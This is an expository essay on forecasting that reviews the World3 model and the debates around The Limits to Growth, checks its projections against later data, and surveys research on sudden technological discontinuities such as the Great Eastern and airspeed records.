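The simulation, World3, tracks five main quantities: population, industrial capital (factories and machines), food, non-renewable resources and pollution. Its builders used system dynamics, a method that the MIT engineer Jay Forrester had developed to simulate factories and supply chains. Forrester had earlier built a simpler world model, World2, and some of the best-known criticism of *The Limits to Growth* was actually aimed at World2.

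Two processes drive growth in World3. People have children, who grow up and have children of their own, and factories make machinery for more factories. Both are positive feedback loops, in which an increase leads to a further increase. As long as births exceed deaths and machinery is built faster than it wears out, population and capital grow exponentially. In the late 1960s, the world's population was growing by about 2 per cent a year and its industrial output by 7 per cent.

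The five quantities also affect one another. Factories supply tractors and fertiliser, which raise harvests, and better-fed people live longer. But factories use up resources and cause pollution, which shortens lives and damages crops. As the richest ores run out, mines need more capital for every tonne they produce, which leaves less for everything else. After a generation or two, rising incomes lead couples to want fewer children, so World3 includes part of the demographic transition that von Foerster's formula left out.

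Many of these effects arrive late. A baby takes about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, and some cancers appear twenty years after exposure to the chemical that caused them. Meadows and colleagues also simulated how the insecticide DDT moves through air, sea and fish. If the world had started to cut its use of DDT in 1970 and stopped altogether by 2000, the amount in fish would still have risen for more than ten years and would not have returned to its 1970 level until 1995.

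Delays like these explain why growth in World3 overshoots its limits. A logistic S-curve has no such delay, so growth slows as soon as the quantity gets near its ceiling. But suppose a pollutant does visible harm only twenty years after its release. Between the first dangerous release and the first sign of damage, emissions will almost quadruple if they grow by 7 per cent a year, but rise by only about a fifth if they grow by 1 per cent.

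Overshoot alone need not be a disaster, because a population can rise above its limit, fall back and settle. It collapses when the excess destroys something it depends on. Deer without predators may graze their range so heavily that the soil erodes, and afterwards the land feeds fewer deer. World3 has several such processes. Industry uses up ores that nothing replaces, and farmers who farm their land too intensively lose some of it to erosion.

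### The standard run and the technology runs

In the standard run, people keep behaving as they did between 1900 and 1970. The simulated population rises from 1.6 billion to 3.5 billion over those years, close to the real figures. In 1970, about 95 per cent of the original resources are still in the ground, but growing industry then uses them quickly. Extraction takes more and more capital until investment can no longer replace worn-out machinery. Industrial output collapses, and farming declines too because it depends on industry for fertiliser and fuel. Population keeps rising for a while because there are so many young people, then falls as food and medical care run short.

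Meadows and colleagues considered the exact timing meaningless, so they printed their graphs without vertical scales and made the time axis deliberately vague. Readers have still put dates on the curves. For example, Resilience, an environmental website, says that in the standard run industrial output starts to fall in the mid-2020s and population in the mid-2030s.

The obvious objection is that the world might have more resources or better technology than the standard run allows. The MIT team tried both:

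| Run | Assumptions | What ends growth |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Enough resources in 1970 for 250 years at that year's rate of use | Resource depletion |
| Doubled resources | Twice the standard stock | Pollution |
| Recycling | Doubled resources, and from 1975 a unit of output needs only a quarter as much newly mined material | Pollution |
| Pollution control | Recycling run, plus a cut of three-quarters in pollution per unit of output | Food shortage once farmland runs out |
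| Higher yields | Pollution-control run, plus a doubling of farm yields | Pollution, because industrial output grows about fourfold |
| Birth control | Pollution-control run, plus perfect voluntary birth control | Food shortage, about 20 years later |
| All together | All the improvements above | Soil erosion, resource depletion and pollution at once, before 2100 |

Other runs avoided collapse, but in them people chose to end growth. Herrington's *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021) describes a "stabilized world" in which people combine the new technology with small families and a deliberate cap on industrial output. *The Limits to Growth* recommended this course, so it didn't predict unavoidable doom as the opening page of *The Population Bomb* did.

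World3 is not a trend extrapolation in the ordinary sense, since its curves turn down. Meadows and colleagues thought extrapolation suited the near future and quantities that other trends hardly affect. They built a simulation because their five quantities affect one another. But World3 does assume that the causes of past growth keep working in the same way. In the model, families respond to income and consumers respond to wealth as they did in recent history. The MIT team expected people to behave differently once a decline began, and claimed no validity for the curves beyond that point. Fixed relationships are usually a better basis for a forecast than a fixed growth rate, but the forecaster still has to assume that they will hold.

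The team also insisted that none of the runs was a prediction. They compared what they could learn from World3 to knowing that a ball thrown upwards will come down, without knowing how high it will go. Even knowledge that vague is a forecast, and elsewhere in the book they wrote that without major change growth would "certainly stop within the next century". So it seems fair to judge them on the general shape of the curves and the hundred-year limit.

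### The table of reserves

Other chapters of the book do extrapolate, and they have aged worst. They projected about 7 billion people in 2000, but the actual number was 6.2 billion. They also projected a desperate shortage of farmland before 2000 if each person still needed 0.4 hectares and population growth did not slow. Population growth did slow, and higher yields mattered even more. The world now has about 0.2 hectares of cropland per person but more food per person than it had then.

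The most notorious extrapolation in *The Limits to Growth* is a table that estimates how long known reserves of nineteen minerals and fuels would last. Its "static index" is the number of years of supply at the current rate of use, while its "exponential index" assumes that use keeps growing at its current rate. The book's worked example is chromium, a metal used in stainless steel.

The world had 775 million tonnes of known chromium reserves and mined 1.85 million tonnes a year. Dividing one by the other gives a static index of almost 419 years, which the book rounds to 420. But use was growing by 2.6 per cent a year. Call the static index s, the growth rate r and the current yearly use u, so that reserves equal u·s. The lifetime T then follows in three steps:

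1. Use after t years is u·e^(rt), and adding it up from now until year T gives u·(e^(rT) − 1)/r.
2. Reserves run out when this total equals u·s, so e^(rT) = rs + 1.
3. Taking logarithms gives T = ln(rs + 1)/r.

For chromium, rs is 0.026 × 419, or about 10.9. Adding 1 and taking the natural logarithm gives 2.48, and dividing this by 0.026 gives 95 years. The supply runs out more than three centuries sooner than it would at constant use because yearly use grows to almost twelve times its starting level.

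Finding more ore extends the supply surprisingly little. With five times the reserves, the formula gives 154 years. When rs is large, each doubling of reserves adds roughly ln 2/r years, or one doubling time of consumption. The arithmetic is correct, and it is a good reason to distrust promises of centuries of supply "at current rates of use".

The list of supposed predictions comes from this table. The exponential index was 9 years for gold, 13 for mercury, 15 for tin, 18 for zinc, 20 for oil and 21 for copper and lead. Adding these figures to 1972 gives run-out dates of 1981 for gold, 1992 for oil and 1993 for copper. *The Limits to Growth model* (Herrington, 2022) traces the claim that the book forecast a collapse by 1990 to a 1972 *New York Times* review and a 1989 *Forbes* article. Even the UN's environment programme repeated the claim.

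The critics left out the condition that no new reserves would be found, which Meadows and colleagues did not expect to hold. The next column of the same table multiplies all reserves by five, which moves the exhaustion dates to 2022 for oil and 2020 for copper. The misreading is understandable, though, because Meadows and colleagues called the index a "probable lifetime" and wrote that copper "would actually last only 21 years" at the present rate of growth.

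Even the fivefold allowance was too small for some minerals. Reserves are only the deposits that companies have found and can mine profitably at current prices, so exploration and better equipment keep adding to them. Since 1972, miners have produced more than ten times the gold the table listed. The world has burned about three times the listed oil, and proven oil reserves are now more than three times as large as they were in 1972.

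World3 treats all non-renewable resources as a single stock instead of using the table's figures. It starts with 250 years' supply, far more than the table gives for oil or copper. But the same arithmetic helps to explain the standard run. If use grows by 4 per cent a year, a 250-year supply lasts 60 years, or until about 2030, and doubling the supply adds only 16 years.

### Could technology keep up?

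Critics immediately noticed that each improvement in the technology runs happens only once. Pollution per unit of output falls to a quarter of its old level in 1975 and stays there, while output continues to grow. At 4 per cent growth, output doubles twice in about 35 years, which cancels the gain.

The result of the simulation depends heavily on whether technology improves in one step or continuously. If output grows by k per cent a year and technology cuts pollution per unit of output by g per cent a year, pollution grows by roughly k − g per cent a year. Once g is as large as k, pollution stops growing, and there is no crisis to postpone. The same is true of ore per tonne of steel or land per tonne of wheat.

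A group at the University of Sussex made this argument at length in 1973, in a book published abroad as *Models of Doom*. They added continuing improvements to the parts of World3 that lacked them, such as resource discovery and pollution control. This postponed collapse indefinitely, as long as the improvements kept pace with consumption. They also objected that many of World3's equations rested on little data.

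The ecologist Robert Boyd had already modified Forrester's World2 in a similar way. In a 1972 article in *Science*, he added technology as a growing quantity that raised food production and reduced pollution and resource use. He also made births fall more as people became richer. In his version, the world reached a high standard of living with a stable population. Boyd did not claim that this would happen. Because the model produced the optimists' future once he built in their beliefs, he concluded that it could not settle the argument between them and Forrester.

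The MIT team answered that technology is never free and rarely quick. *The Limits to Growth* had already given evidence of rising costs. A sugar factory that removed all the organic waste from its water would pay a hundred times as much as one that removed 30 per cent. Between 1951 and 1966, world food production rose 34 per cent, but farmers' yearly spending rose 63 per cent on tractors and 146 per cent on nitrate fertiliser. The team's reply to Sussex, printed in Sussex's own *Models of Doom*, attributed much of the disagreement to different views of human beings and their place in nature.

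MacNeil accuses the Sussex group of a double standard, because they demanded precise data from MIT and then put their faith in technical progress. He is hostile to their whole approach, but he has a point. Nobody in 1973 had data showing that pollution control would improve at a steady rate for a century, so assuming that it would was also an extrapolation. The MIT team extrapolated growth in demand and assumed a few large steps in technology, while the Sussex group extrapolated both demand and technical progress.

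Later versions of World3 included much of what critics such as Boyd and the Sussex group wanted. Nebel, Kling and colleagues (2023) explain in *Recalibration of limits to growth* that the 2004 version has a separate technology sector that adapts to conditions. In the "comprehensive technology" scenario, according to Herrington, technology improves by as much as 4 per cent a year. The cost of this technology eventually causes some decline, but there is no collapse. World3's authors still doubted that such progress was likely.

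The economist William Nordhaus attacked the data more directly in his 1973 article on World2, subtitled "Measurement without Data", complaining that Forrester had not tested his relationships against real figures. He argued, for example, that birth rates in the model responded to rising incomes in the wrong direction. Forrester and two colleagues replied that Nordhaus had varied one influence on births while holding the others constant, whereas real countries grow richer, better fed and more crowded at the same time. Their reply about birth rates seems to me only partly fair, because a model with so many interacting parts and so little data can be reconciled with almost any single comparison.

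World3 has the same problem. Its builders had hardly any data on how global pollution affects life expectancy, so they drew several possible curves, found that the choice made little difference to the general pattern, and kept the one they thought most likely. They argued, reasonably, that leaving the effect out would be worse, because it would mean assuming that pollution is harmless. But pollution ends growth in the doubled-resources run, so that run relies on some of the weakest numbers in the model. Two 1970s studies by Vermeulen and de Jongh also found World3 sensitive to changes in its parameters, which weakens the team's claim that structure matters far more than exact values.

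Nordhaus also complained that the models lacked prices, which rise when something becomes scarce and push buyers towards substitutes. The MIT team had included prices and substitution in a separate simulation of chromium. In that simulation, the metal stayed affordable for 125 years, compared with 95 under plain exponential growth, and doubling the reserves added another 20 years. Prices delayed the shortage but didn't prevent it, though the team assumed that mining technology would eventually fall behind rising costs.

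In 1992, Nordhaus reviewed the sequel to *The Limits to Growth* in *Lethal Model 2*. He estimated that scarce resources, limited land and environmental damage would together slow economic growth by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year until the middle of the twenty-first century, and that ordinary technical progress would easily outweigh this. The *Limits* team's standing answer is that markets react late and ignore damage that nobody pays for.

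Events since then support both sides, depending on the pollutant. The United States has cut its emissions of sulphur dioxide, which causes acid rain, by more than 90 per cent since 1970, while its economy has roughly quadrupled. In World3's terms, g was much larger than k. But the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have more than doubled, and the concentration in the air has risen from under 330 parts per million to over 420. Herrington says this illustrates one of the book's key messages, that there is more than one limit, and that readers almost completely missed it. People overcame the fuel shortage they feared in the 1970s by finding more fossil fuel, and burning it brought them to the next limit. Climate change is the best real example of what the doubled-resources run describes, though that doesn't mean the rest of the run will come true.

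### Fifty years of data

Several researchers have compared World3 with what happened. The physicist Graham Turner did so three times between 2008 and 2014. According to Herrington, Turner checked the main variables against the standard run, the comprehensive-technology run and the stabilized world, and found that the standard run fitted much better than the other two. He didn't include the run with doubled resources, so his results don't show whether it would have fitted even better.

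Herrington used the 2004 version of the model and added the doubled-resources run. She gathered data on ten variables, using proxies for those that nobody measures directly, such as carbon dioxide and plastic for pollution. She then measured how far each scenario was from the latest figures, how much its recent rate of change differed from the real one, and its average error since 1990. The comprehensive technology scenario fit best or tied for best on seven variables, doubled resources on six, the standard run on four and the stabilized world on three. She concluded that growth would probably halt within about a decade, but that the data did not show whether collapse would follow.

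Nebel and colleagues went further and adjusted the model to fit the data. They varied 35 of World3's parameters, one at a time, and kept each change that brought eight variables closer to the record of the past fifty years. This cut the average error by 18 per cent compared with the standard run. The adjusted model still shows a collapse from lack of resources between 2024 and 2030, and most variables peak somewhat higher than before. Before any adjustment, the standard run fitted slightly better than the doubled-resources run, the reverse of Herrington's result.

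Some of the new parameters are hard to believe. The recalibrated model has a labour force equal to 102 per cent of the people it is drawn from, and a delay of more than a century before pollution takes effect, up from twenty years. The fitted amount of resources also depended partly on where the computer search started. Because minimising error alone can produce such values whenever they improve the fit, the improved fit is weak evidence for the collapse that the model then projects.

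All three comparisons have a deeper problem, which is that a run that ends in collapse looks much like one that doesn't until it reaches its turning point, just as S-curves with different ceilings look alike in their early years. Herrington herself says that her scenarios hardly separate before 2020. In the stabilized world scenario, humanity adopts small families and limits industrial output from 2002. The world never adopted these policies, yet the scenario was the closest fit on three variables, only one fewer than the standard run. If the data can barely rule out this scenario, they provide little evidence about what will happen in 2040.

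None of the comparisons included a simpler forecasting method, either. World population was about 4.4 billion in 1980 and 5.3 billion in 1990. A straight line through those points gives about 8.0 billion for 2020, within 3 per cent of the actual number. Herrington's four scenarios were between 5 and 11 per cent too low. Staying reasonably close on many variables at once counts in World3's favour, but decades of steady growth are not a hard test of a model.

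Food and deaths are a harder test, because a collapse in World3 affects people through them. In all four of Herrington's scenarios, food per person was already falling at the end of her data, while her figures imply that the real supply was still rising. The death rate had stopped falling in the scenarios but was still falling in the world. The recalibrated model did no better on food. When Nebel and colleagues scored it on yearly changes, its error was about as large as that of a forecast that food per person would stay constant.

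They pointed to some signs of a downturn. Their index of human welfare fell after 2019, and the world's death rate rose in 2020 for the first time since 1964. But the Covid-19 pandemic is a much simpler explanation for both, and global life expectancy has since passed its earlier peak. They also acknowledged that industrial production had only slowed, with no sign of a turning point.

World manufacturing grew in both 2024 and 2025, according to UNIDO, the UN's industrial agency. The FAO puts the average food supply in the early 2020s at nearly 3,000 calories per person per day, and farmers harvested a record cereal crop of about 3 billion tonnes in 2025. The downturn in the standard run is therefore late, at the very least. A delay of a few years is weak evidence against a model with such vague timing. But if industrial output and food per person are still rising in the mid-2030s, it will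 be hard to defend the standard run even as a rough guide. The doubled-resources run would take a little longer to test, since Herrington dates its halt in growth to about 2030 and its collapse to about 2040.

### The bet on metal prices

While modellers argued about the distant future, the economist Julian Simon wanted a test that would end within a few years. He believed that human ingenuity would keep making raw materials cheaper, and in 1980 he offered to bet on the price of any of them. Paul Ehrlich and the scientists John Harte and John Holdren accepted and chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten.

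Ehrlich's side bought, on paper, $200 worth of each metal at the prices of 29 September 1980, or $1,000 in all. If the same quantities cost more ten years later, after adjusting for inflation, Simon would pay Ehrlich's side the difference, and if they cost less, Ehrlich's side would pay him. Simon took the greater risk, since prices could rise without limit but could not fall below zero.

The world gained more than 800 million people during the decade, and the real price of all five metals fell. In October 1990, Ehrlich posted Simon a cheque for $576.07, because the metals had lost about 58 per cent of their value. Prices fell partly for reasons Simon expected, such as new mines and cheaper substitutes, and partly for reasons he did not. For example, an international agreement had propped up the price of tin for years, and when it broke down in 1985, the price roughly halved.

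Simon was also lucky that the bet began near the top of a commodity boom, just before a deep recession. Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010), in *Luck or Skill?*, calculated that Ehrlich would have won the same bet in a little over 60 per cent of other ten-year periods since 1900.

This doesn't mean Ehrlich was right about scarcity. Most of those periods overlap, so a century of prices contains only about ten separate decades. Prices can rise in most decades and still end up no higher if the falls are steep enough. Over the twentieth century, real metal prices showed no lasting rise despite an enormous increase in mining. But a single decade was much too short to decide the question, so either man could have lost the bet while being right about the century.

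The bet is even weaker evidence about *The Limits to Growth*. Chromium was one of the five metals, and in the MIT team's simulation its price stays low for decades while mines use up the ore, then climbs steeply near the end. Someone relying on that simulation would have expected a low price in 1990, as Simon did.

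## How often does technology advance in sudden large steps?

The MIT study *The Limits to Growth* assumed a few large steps in technology, while its critics at Sussex assumed steady progress. The history of technology contains both. The greatest risk to forecasts that extend trends is a discontinuity, a single advance worth many years of progress at the earlier rate, because it can make a forecast obsolete at once. Very large discontinuities seem to be rare, perhaps one per thousand years in a given trend, but the count depends heavily on the curve and measure the researcher chooses.

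### From Schumpeter to Tushman and Anderson

The Austrian economist Joseph Schumpeter thought that the most important innovations break with the past. He wrote that no number of mail coaches added together will ever make a railway. In *Business Cycles* (1939), he argued that innovations come in clusters, because the first firm to succeed with a new idea clears the way for imitators. He linked the clusters to waves of boom and slump that each lasted about half a century. In a 1940 review of the book, the economist Simon Kuznets doubted that the statistics showed such waves.

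For a 1986 article, Michael Tushman and Philip Anderson studied three American industries (airlines, cement and minicomputers) from their beginnings to 1980. They chose a measure of performance for each industry, such as the daily output of the largest cement kiln, and looked for the few occasions when the best product improved far more than usual. In airlines, these came with the DC-3 in 1936, jet airliners in 1959 and wide-bodied jets about ten years later. Long periods of small improvements separated the jumps.

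Tushman and Anderson were mainly interested in what jumps do to existing firms. Some jumps are "competence-enhancing". Airlines that bought jets could still use their routes and most of what their staff knew. Others are "competence-destroying", as when the rotary kiln replaced older kilns and cement makers had to learn a different process. Tushman and Anderson expected competence-destroying jumps to bring in new firms and competence-enhancing ones to strengthen established firms. According to AcaWiki's summary of the article, *Technological discontinuities and organizational environments*, the data supported their basic hypotheses, although there were no competence-destroying jumps to examine in the airline industry. Tushman and Anderson also found that published demand forecasts tended to be less accurate in the years after a jump than before it.

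In a 1990 follow-up on cement, glass and minicomputers, Anderson and Tushman found that the first version of a breakthrough never became the industry's standard design, and that sales always peaked after a standard emerged. So even a forecaster who knows the date of a breakthrough has to guess when most people will use it. But a few industries can't show how common jumps are in technology generally.

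### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, tried to find out. Its researchers wanted to know whether AI might suddenly leap ahead, so they collected the histories of other technologies. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how they measure a jump in years:

jump = (new record − old record) / earlier progress per year − years since the old record

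Suppose the old record of 600 units was set five years ago, and records had been rising by 2 units a year. A new product now reaches 800 units. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the earlier rate, and only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation uses the logarithms of the records.

AI Impacts counts jumps of more than ten years' progress and calls those of more than a hundred years "large". A researcher then judges whether each jump is "robust", meaning it clearly departs from an established trend. A new record doesn't qualify as robust if it only departs from a line drawn through a few scattered points.

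The formula subtracts the waiting time, so a technology that stands still for a century and then returns to its old trend all at once has not jumped. The formula also divides by the earlier rate of progress, so slow trends can produce enormous jumps. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of explosives. Over about a thousand years, they went from half the strength of TNT to twice its strength, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. That advance equals about 5,600 years of progress if explosives had been improving exponentially, doubling every 500 years, or 3 million years if they had been improving by the same amount every year. It was a jump under either assumption, but few cases are this clear.

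### Ten large jumps

Katja Grace, the group's lead researcher, puts the number of trends at 37 in one place and 38 in another. In these, she and her colleagues found ten events that caused a large, robust jump:

- the Pyramid of Djoser, in the height of buildings
- the steamship *Great Eastern*, in the size of ships
- the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic
- the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic
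- the George Washington Bridge in New York, in the length of a single span
- the Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired shells 25 miles high
- nuclear weapons
- intercontinental missiles
- a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at a much higher temperature than earlier materials

About 32 per cent of the trends contained at least one of these jumps. This figure can't serve as a base rate, because the researchers went looking for jumps. They asked for suggestions on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt changes. They collected about ninety suggestions and investigated some of the ones they could find data for. Grace therefore treats 32 per cent as an upper bound.

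Nuño Sempere tried to avoid this problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors were probably not thinking about jumps. He read about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, and judged that 19 had jumped and that 12 of them, or 24 per cent of the 50, had made big jumps. He guessed that a third of the big jumps would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which would lower the share to 8 per cent.

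His guess seems about right. An AI Impacts researcher replied that the group had studied seven of the 12 technologies with a plausibly big jump, and had confirmed the jump in three. If the same share of all 12 were confirmed, about five of the 50 technologies, or 10 per cent, would have had a big jump. But seven cases is a very small sample, and both estimates depend on one person's quick judgements.

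These percentages cover a technology's whole recorded history, while most forecasters care about the next ten or twenty years. Grace found an average of one large, robust jump per thousand years in each trend, and Sempere found about the same rate. At that rate, a particular trend has about a 1 per cent chance of such a jump in the next ten years. The chance is probably higher for a modern technology, since most of the jumps happened after 1800. Smaller jumps are much more common. Large jumps also accounted for about 14 per cent of all the progress in Grace's trends. Ignoring them usually won't hurt a forecast, but when it does, the error will be very large.

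Jumps were more common in measures of a single product feature, such as the size of a ship. These averaged 4.6 jumps of any size per trend, compared with 0.7 for other measures. One ambitious customer or engineer can get an oversized ship built but would find it much harder to double an industry's output. Large profits also seem to make jumps rarer, presumably because many people are already looking for the next improvement. Steven Byrnes, who thinks AI could make a sudden leap, concedes in *Foom and Doom 1* that few very profitable technologies have had breakthroughs that could have come many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases and, arguably, nuclear chain reactions.

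A jump can also be the start of faster growth. Grace noticed a sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the trends, and in 14 of them it coincided with a jump. The record temperature for superconductors, which conduct electricity without resistance, rose from around 30 degrees above absolute zero in 1986 to over 90 in 1987 and about 125 by 1988. The rate of progress can also change without a clear jump. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) suggests this happened when AI models that reason step by step arrived. But fast growth after a jump may not last. Egyptian builders went from a 62.5-metre structure to a 146.5-metre one in about a century, and then nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years.

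### The Great Eastern

The *Great Eastern*, which Isambard Kingdom Brunel built to carry passengers to Asia and Australia, was about six times as large by volume as any other ship afloat when she was launched in 1858. No complete record of the world's largest ships exists, so AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* (2019) compares her with the Royal Navy's largest warships. These are a reasonable substitute because the largest ship in the world three years before her launch was only slightly bigger than the biggest warship.

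The record warship measured 1,883 tons in 1701 and 3,759 tons in 1852, by an old formula for cargo capacity, so the record took about 150 years to double. The *Great Eastern* measured 22,990 tons, a little over two and a half doublings more. At the old pace, reaching that size would have taken almost another 400 years. AI Impacts calculates a jump of 416 years by capacity and 407 by weight.

Those figures assume exponential growth, and other curves fitted to the same warship data give very different answers. The first three rows of the table come from simple arithmetic on the capacities for 1701, 1804 (2,530 tons) and 1852, and the last row is AI Impacts' own result.

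| Curve for the earlier trend | Size of the jump |
|---|---|
| Straight line from 1701 | about 1,500 years |
| Exponential from 1701 | about 390 years |
| Exponential from 1804 | about 210 years |
| Hyperbola | 11 years |

AI Impacts tried fitting a hyperbola because warships had been growing at an increasing rate. One divided by the cube of their capacity fell in a nearly straight line, which would reach zero in about 1869, making capacity infinite. The usual assumptions give eleven jumps of more than ten years' expected progress in the warship data, but this curve gives none.

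The *Great Eastern* is still a jump of 11 years by capacity and 13 by weight, but no ship could have made a larger one. If the trend reaches infinite size in 1869, a ship that appears in 1858 is at most 11 years early, however large it is. A hyperbolic trend can therefore make any advance look ordinary if the advance comes shortly before the date when the trend reaches infinity.

The prediction of infinitely large ships in 1869 was wrong. Nobody built a ship longer than the Great Eastern until 1899, or one with a greater gross tonnage until 1901. The exponential curve was also a poor guide, because it implied a wait of about four centuries and the rest of the industry caught up in about four decades. Sempere's own study of the ship, *Discontinuous Progress in technological trends*, comes closer. It compares the ship's length with that of other passenger ships and finds a jump of about 40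 years, probably because passenger ships had been growing faster than warships.

A jump is the gap between what happened and what was expected from a trend curve, so its size can't be more certain than the curve. AI Impacts assumes that a trend is linear or exponential unless it very clearly isn't. Some such rule is necessary, but many of the results depend on it. For land speed records, AI Impacts (2019) found no jump of more than ten years' expected progress when it fitted one straight line to all the data, but found four when it fitted separate lines to different periods.

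The size of a jump also depends on the scale used to measure it. Yuri Gagarin's flight around the Earth in 1961 took 108 minutes. In *Discontinuous Progress in technological trends*, Sempere puts the flight one year ahead of the trend in hours saved, but 27.5 years ahead if every halving of the travel time counts equally. The first figure is small because no invention can save many more hours once a journey takes only a day or two.

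### Smooth trends made of S-curves

Successive S-curves add up to a smooth long trend only if each new technology arrives before the previous one levels off. Suppose three technologies, A, B and C, have ceilings of 100, 400 and 1,600 units of performance. All three follow logistic curves with a growth rate of 0.2 a year and inflection points in years 0, 10 and 20, respectively. People always use the best one available.

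| Year | A | B | C | Best available | Best if C is ten years late | Best if C never comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 48 | 29 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 | 73 | 108 | 76 | 108 | 108 | 108 |
| 10 | 88 | 200 | 191 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 15 | 95 | 292 | 430 | 430 | 292 | 292 |
| 20 | 98 | 352 | 800 | 800 | 352 | 352 |
| 25 | 99 | 381 | 1,170 | 1,170 | 430 | 381 |
| 30 | 100 | 393 | 1,409 | 1,409 | 800 | 393 |

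If C arrives on time, the best available performance roughly doubles every five years until year 20, even though each technology's growth is slowing throughout. Extending the trend from year 10 would correctly forecast 800 units for year 20. But if C is ten years late, performance is only 352 units in year 20 and doesn't reach 800 until year 30. If C never arrives, performance rises slowly towards 400 units and levels off there.

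The best available performance is the same in all three cases up to year 10, so a forecaster cannot distinguish them by fitting a curve to it. The forecaster would have to assume either that C will arrive on time, by extending an exponential, or that it never will, by fitting an S-curve to B. It would be better to find out whether anyone is working on C. If C is on schedule, then by year 10 it performs almost as well as B and is improving faster, though it has never been the best available.

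New technologies often arrive at irregular intervals. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander of the blog Astral Codex Ten lists landmark discoveries behind today's language models, and dates the last five to 1967, 2010, 2017, 2022 and 2024. Extending these shrinking gaps would also be unreliable, because lists of landmarks nearly always get more crowded towards the present, as people remember recent steps that they will later forget.

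### The airspeed record

In aviation, jets replaced propellers without a sudden large jump in speed, and nothing has yet replaced the fastest jets. The Wright brothers' aeroplane flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, and a German propeller plane reached 469 in 1939. Propellers were then near their limit because their blade tips were approaching the speed of sound, where drag rises steeply. A British jet took the record in 1945 at 606 miles an hour. Although the jet engine transformed aviation, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* shows no jump at this point equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate. The record had already been rising for decades, and nobody had officially broken it during the war.

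The only jump of that size between 1903 and 1976 came in 1956, when another British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, raised the record from 822 miles an hour to 1,132. The record had been rising by about 16 miles an hour a year, so the 310-mile-an-hour increase equaled about 19 years of progress. From then until 1965, according to AI Impacts, the record rose by an average of 129 miles an hour a year, to 2,070. Progress then almost stopped. An American spy plane, the SR-71, set the current record of 2,193 miles an hour in July 1976.

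In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Alexander attributes the rise in the airspeed record to three or four generations of engines, each of which improved until it reached its limits. He thinks the record stalled because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next generation. He is probably right, since faster planes were possible. The rocket-powered X-15 flew at 4,520 miles an hour in 1967, though the flight did not count towards the record because a bomber had carried the plane into the air. But missiles could already deliver warheads much faster than any bomber, satellites could photograph an enemy without risking a pilot, and airlines found few routes on which supersonic flight was profitable.

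A forecaster in 1965 who extended the speed record's growth over the previous decade would have predicted about 3,500 miles an hour for 1976 and almost 10,000 for 2026. A forecaster in 1955 who extended the older rise of 16 miles an hour a year would have been badly wrong by 1965, when the actual record was more than twice the forecast. Yet the same line gives about 1,960 miles an hour for 2026, only 11 per cent below the real record. That is mostly luck, but it shows that a decade of fast growth is a poor guide to the next sixty years.

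### Is some measure always smooth?

Some people argue that progress only looks sudden because people watch the wrong measure. A historian who searches long enough can usually find something that improved gradually before any famous invention. A commenter on Sempere's survey replied that this makes the idea of continuity nearly useless, because a smooth curve means less the more archives and variables people search to find it. He asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' point of view.

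His point about searching is good, because if any measure is allowed, no possible history could count against the claim that progress is smooth. Anyone can also invent a measure that jumps. AI Impacts excluded such measures, giving the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street around the time her household discovered which shop sold it most cheaply.

A smooth measure is useful to a forecaster only if someone could have chosen it beforehand and it tracks what people care about. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic meets both conditions. Until 1919, ships were the fastest way to cross, and their speed was rising slowly. Then John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. Grace points out that the aeroplane of 1903 was already about as fast as the record-holding liner of 1909, but could fly only a few hundred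 feet. Planes kept getting faster and flying further, and when their range reached about 1,600 miles, more than a decade of gains in speed cut the time needed to cross the Atlantic all at once.

Anyone could have followed the speed and range of aeroplanes before the war, and the *Daily Mail* was already offering a prize for the crossing. Grace thinks a forecaster could have anticipated intercontinental missiles similarly, because rockets were gaining speed faster than planes. Both technologies resemble C in the table. Each improved gradually, and the jump appeared only in the record it took over from an older technology.

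The smooth curve for the *Great Eastern*, by contrast, was found only more than a century later. Anyone who had used it to forecast in 1858 would have expected ships of unlimited size within about ten years.

Other measures were available in advance but would not have captured the important change. Grace found that nuclear weapons were not clearly cheaper than ordinary explosives for the same destructive power. A military planner in 1940 could easily have tracked that cost, but doing so would not have shown that a single plane would soon be able to destroy a city. Penicillin did not cause an abrupt change in American deaths from syphilis. It seems to have been little more effective than the previous drug once patients took it, but it was far less unpleasant to take.

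The right measure of progress sometimes depends on what the user needs. The first Atlantic telegraph cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship. The cable was a huge jump for a merchant who wanted a price, but no help to someone sending a long report. The total capacity of the Atlantic cables has since grown fairly smoothly, but that trend would not have helped the merchant predict when he could first get his price within a day.

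Commenters on Sempere's post had the same argument about GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. One called GPT-3 almost a textbook case of continuous progress, because OpenAI had already found a steady relationship between a model's size and how well it predicts the next word, and GPT-3 followed it. Another answered that a model can be on trend at predicting words and still make a jump in reasoning or writing code, though he doubted that GPT-3 had. OpenAI had chosen its measure in advance, not in hindsight, but nobody could use it to predict which jobs the next model would be able to do.

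## How do prices, policies and habits bend a trend?

A trend can bend without any new invention, because people respond to it. Buyers use less of a product when it becomes expensive, and governments ban technologies they consider dangerous. Companies may also work harder to keep a trend going because they expect their rivals to. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how strong these responses will be and how soon they will come.

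### Prices

How far scarcity bends a trend depends on how strongly buyers and producers respond to higher prices. Economists measure the buyers' response by the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage fall in use for each 1 per cent rise in price. If use would grow by g per cent a year at a constant price, but the price rises by p per cent a year, then use grows by roughly g − e·p per cent a year, where e is the elasticity.

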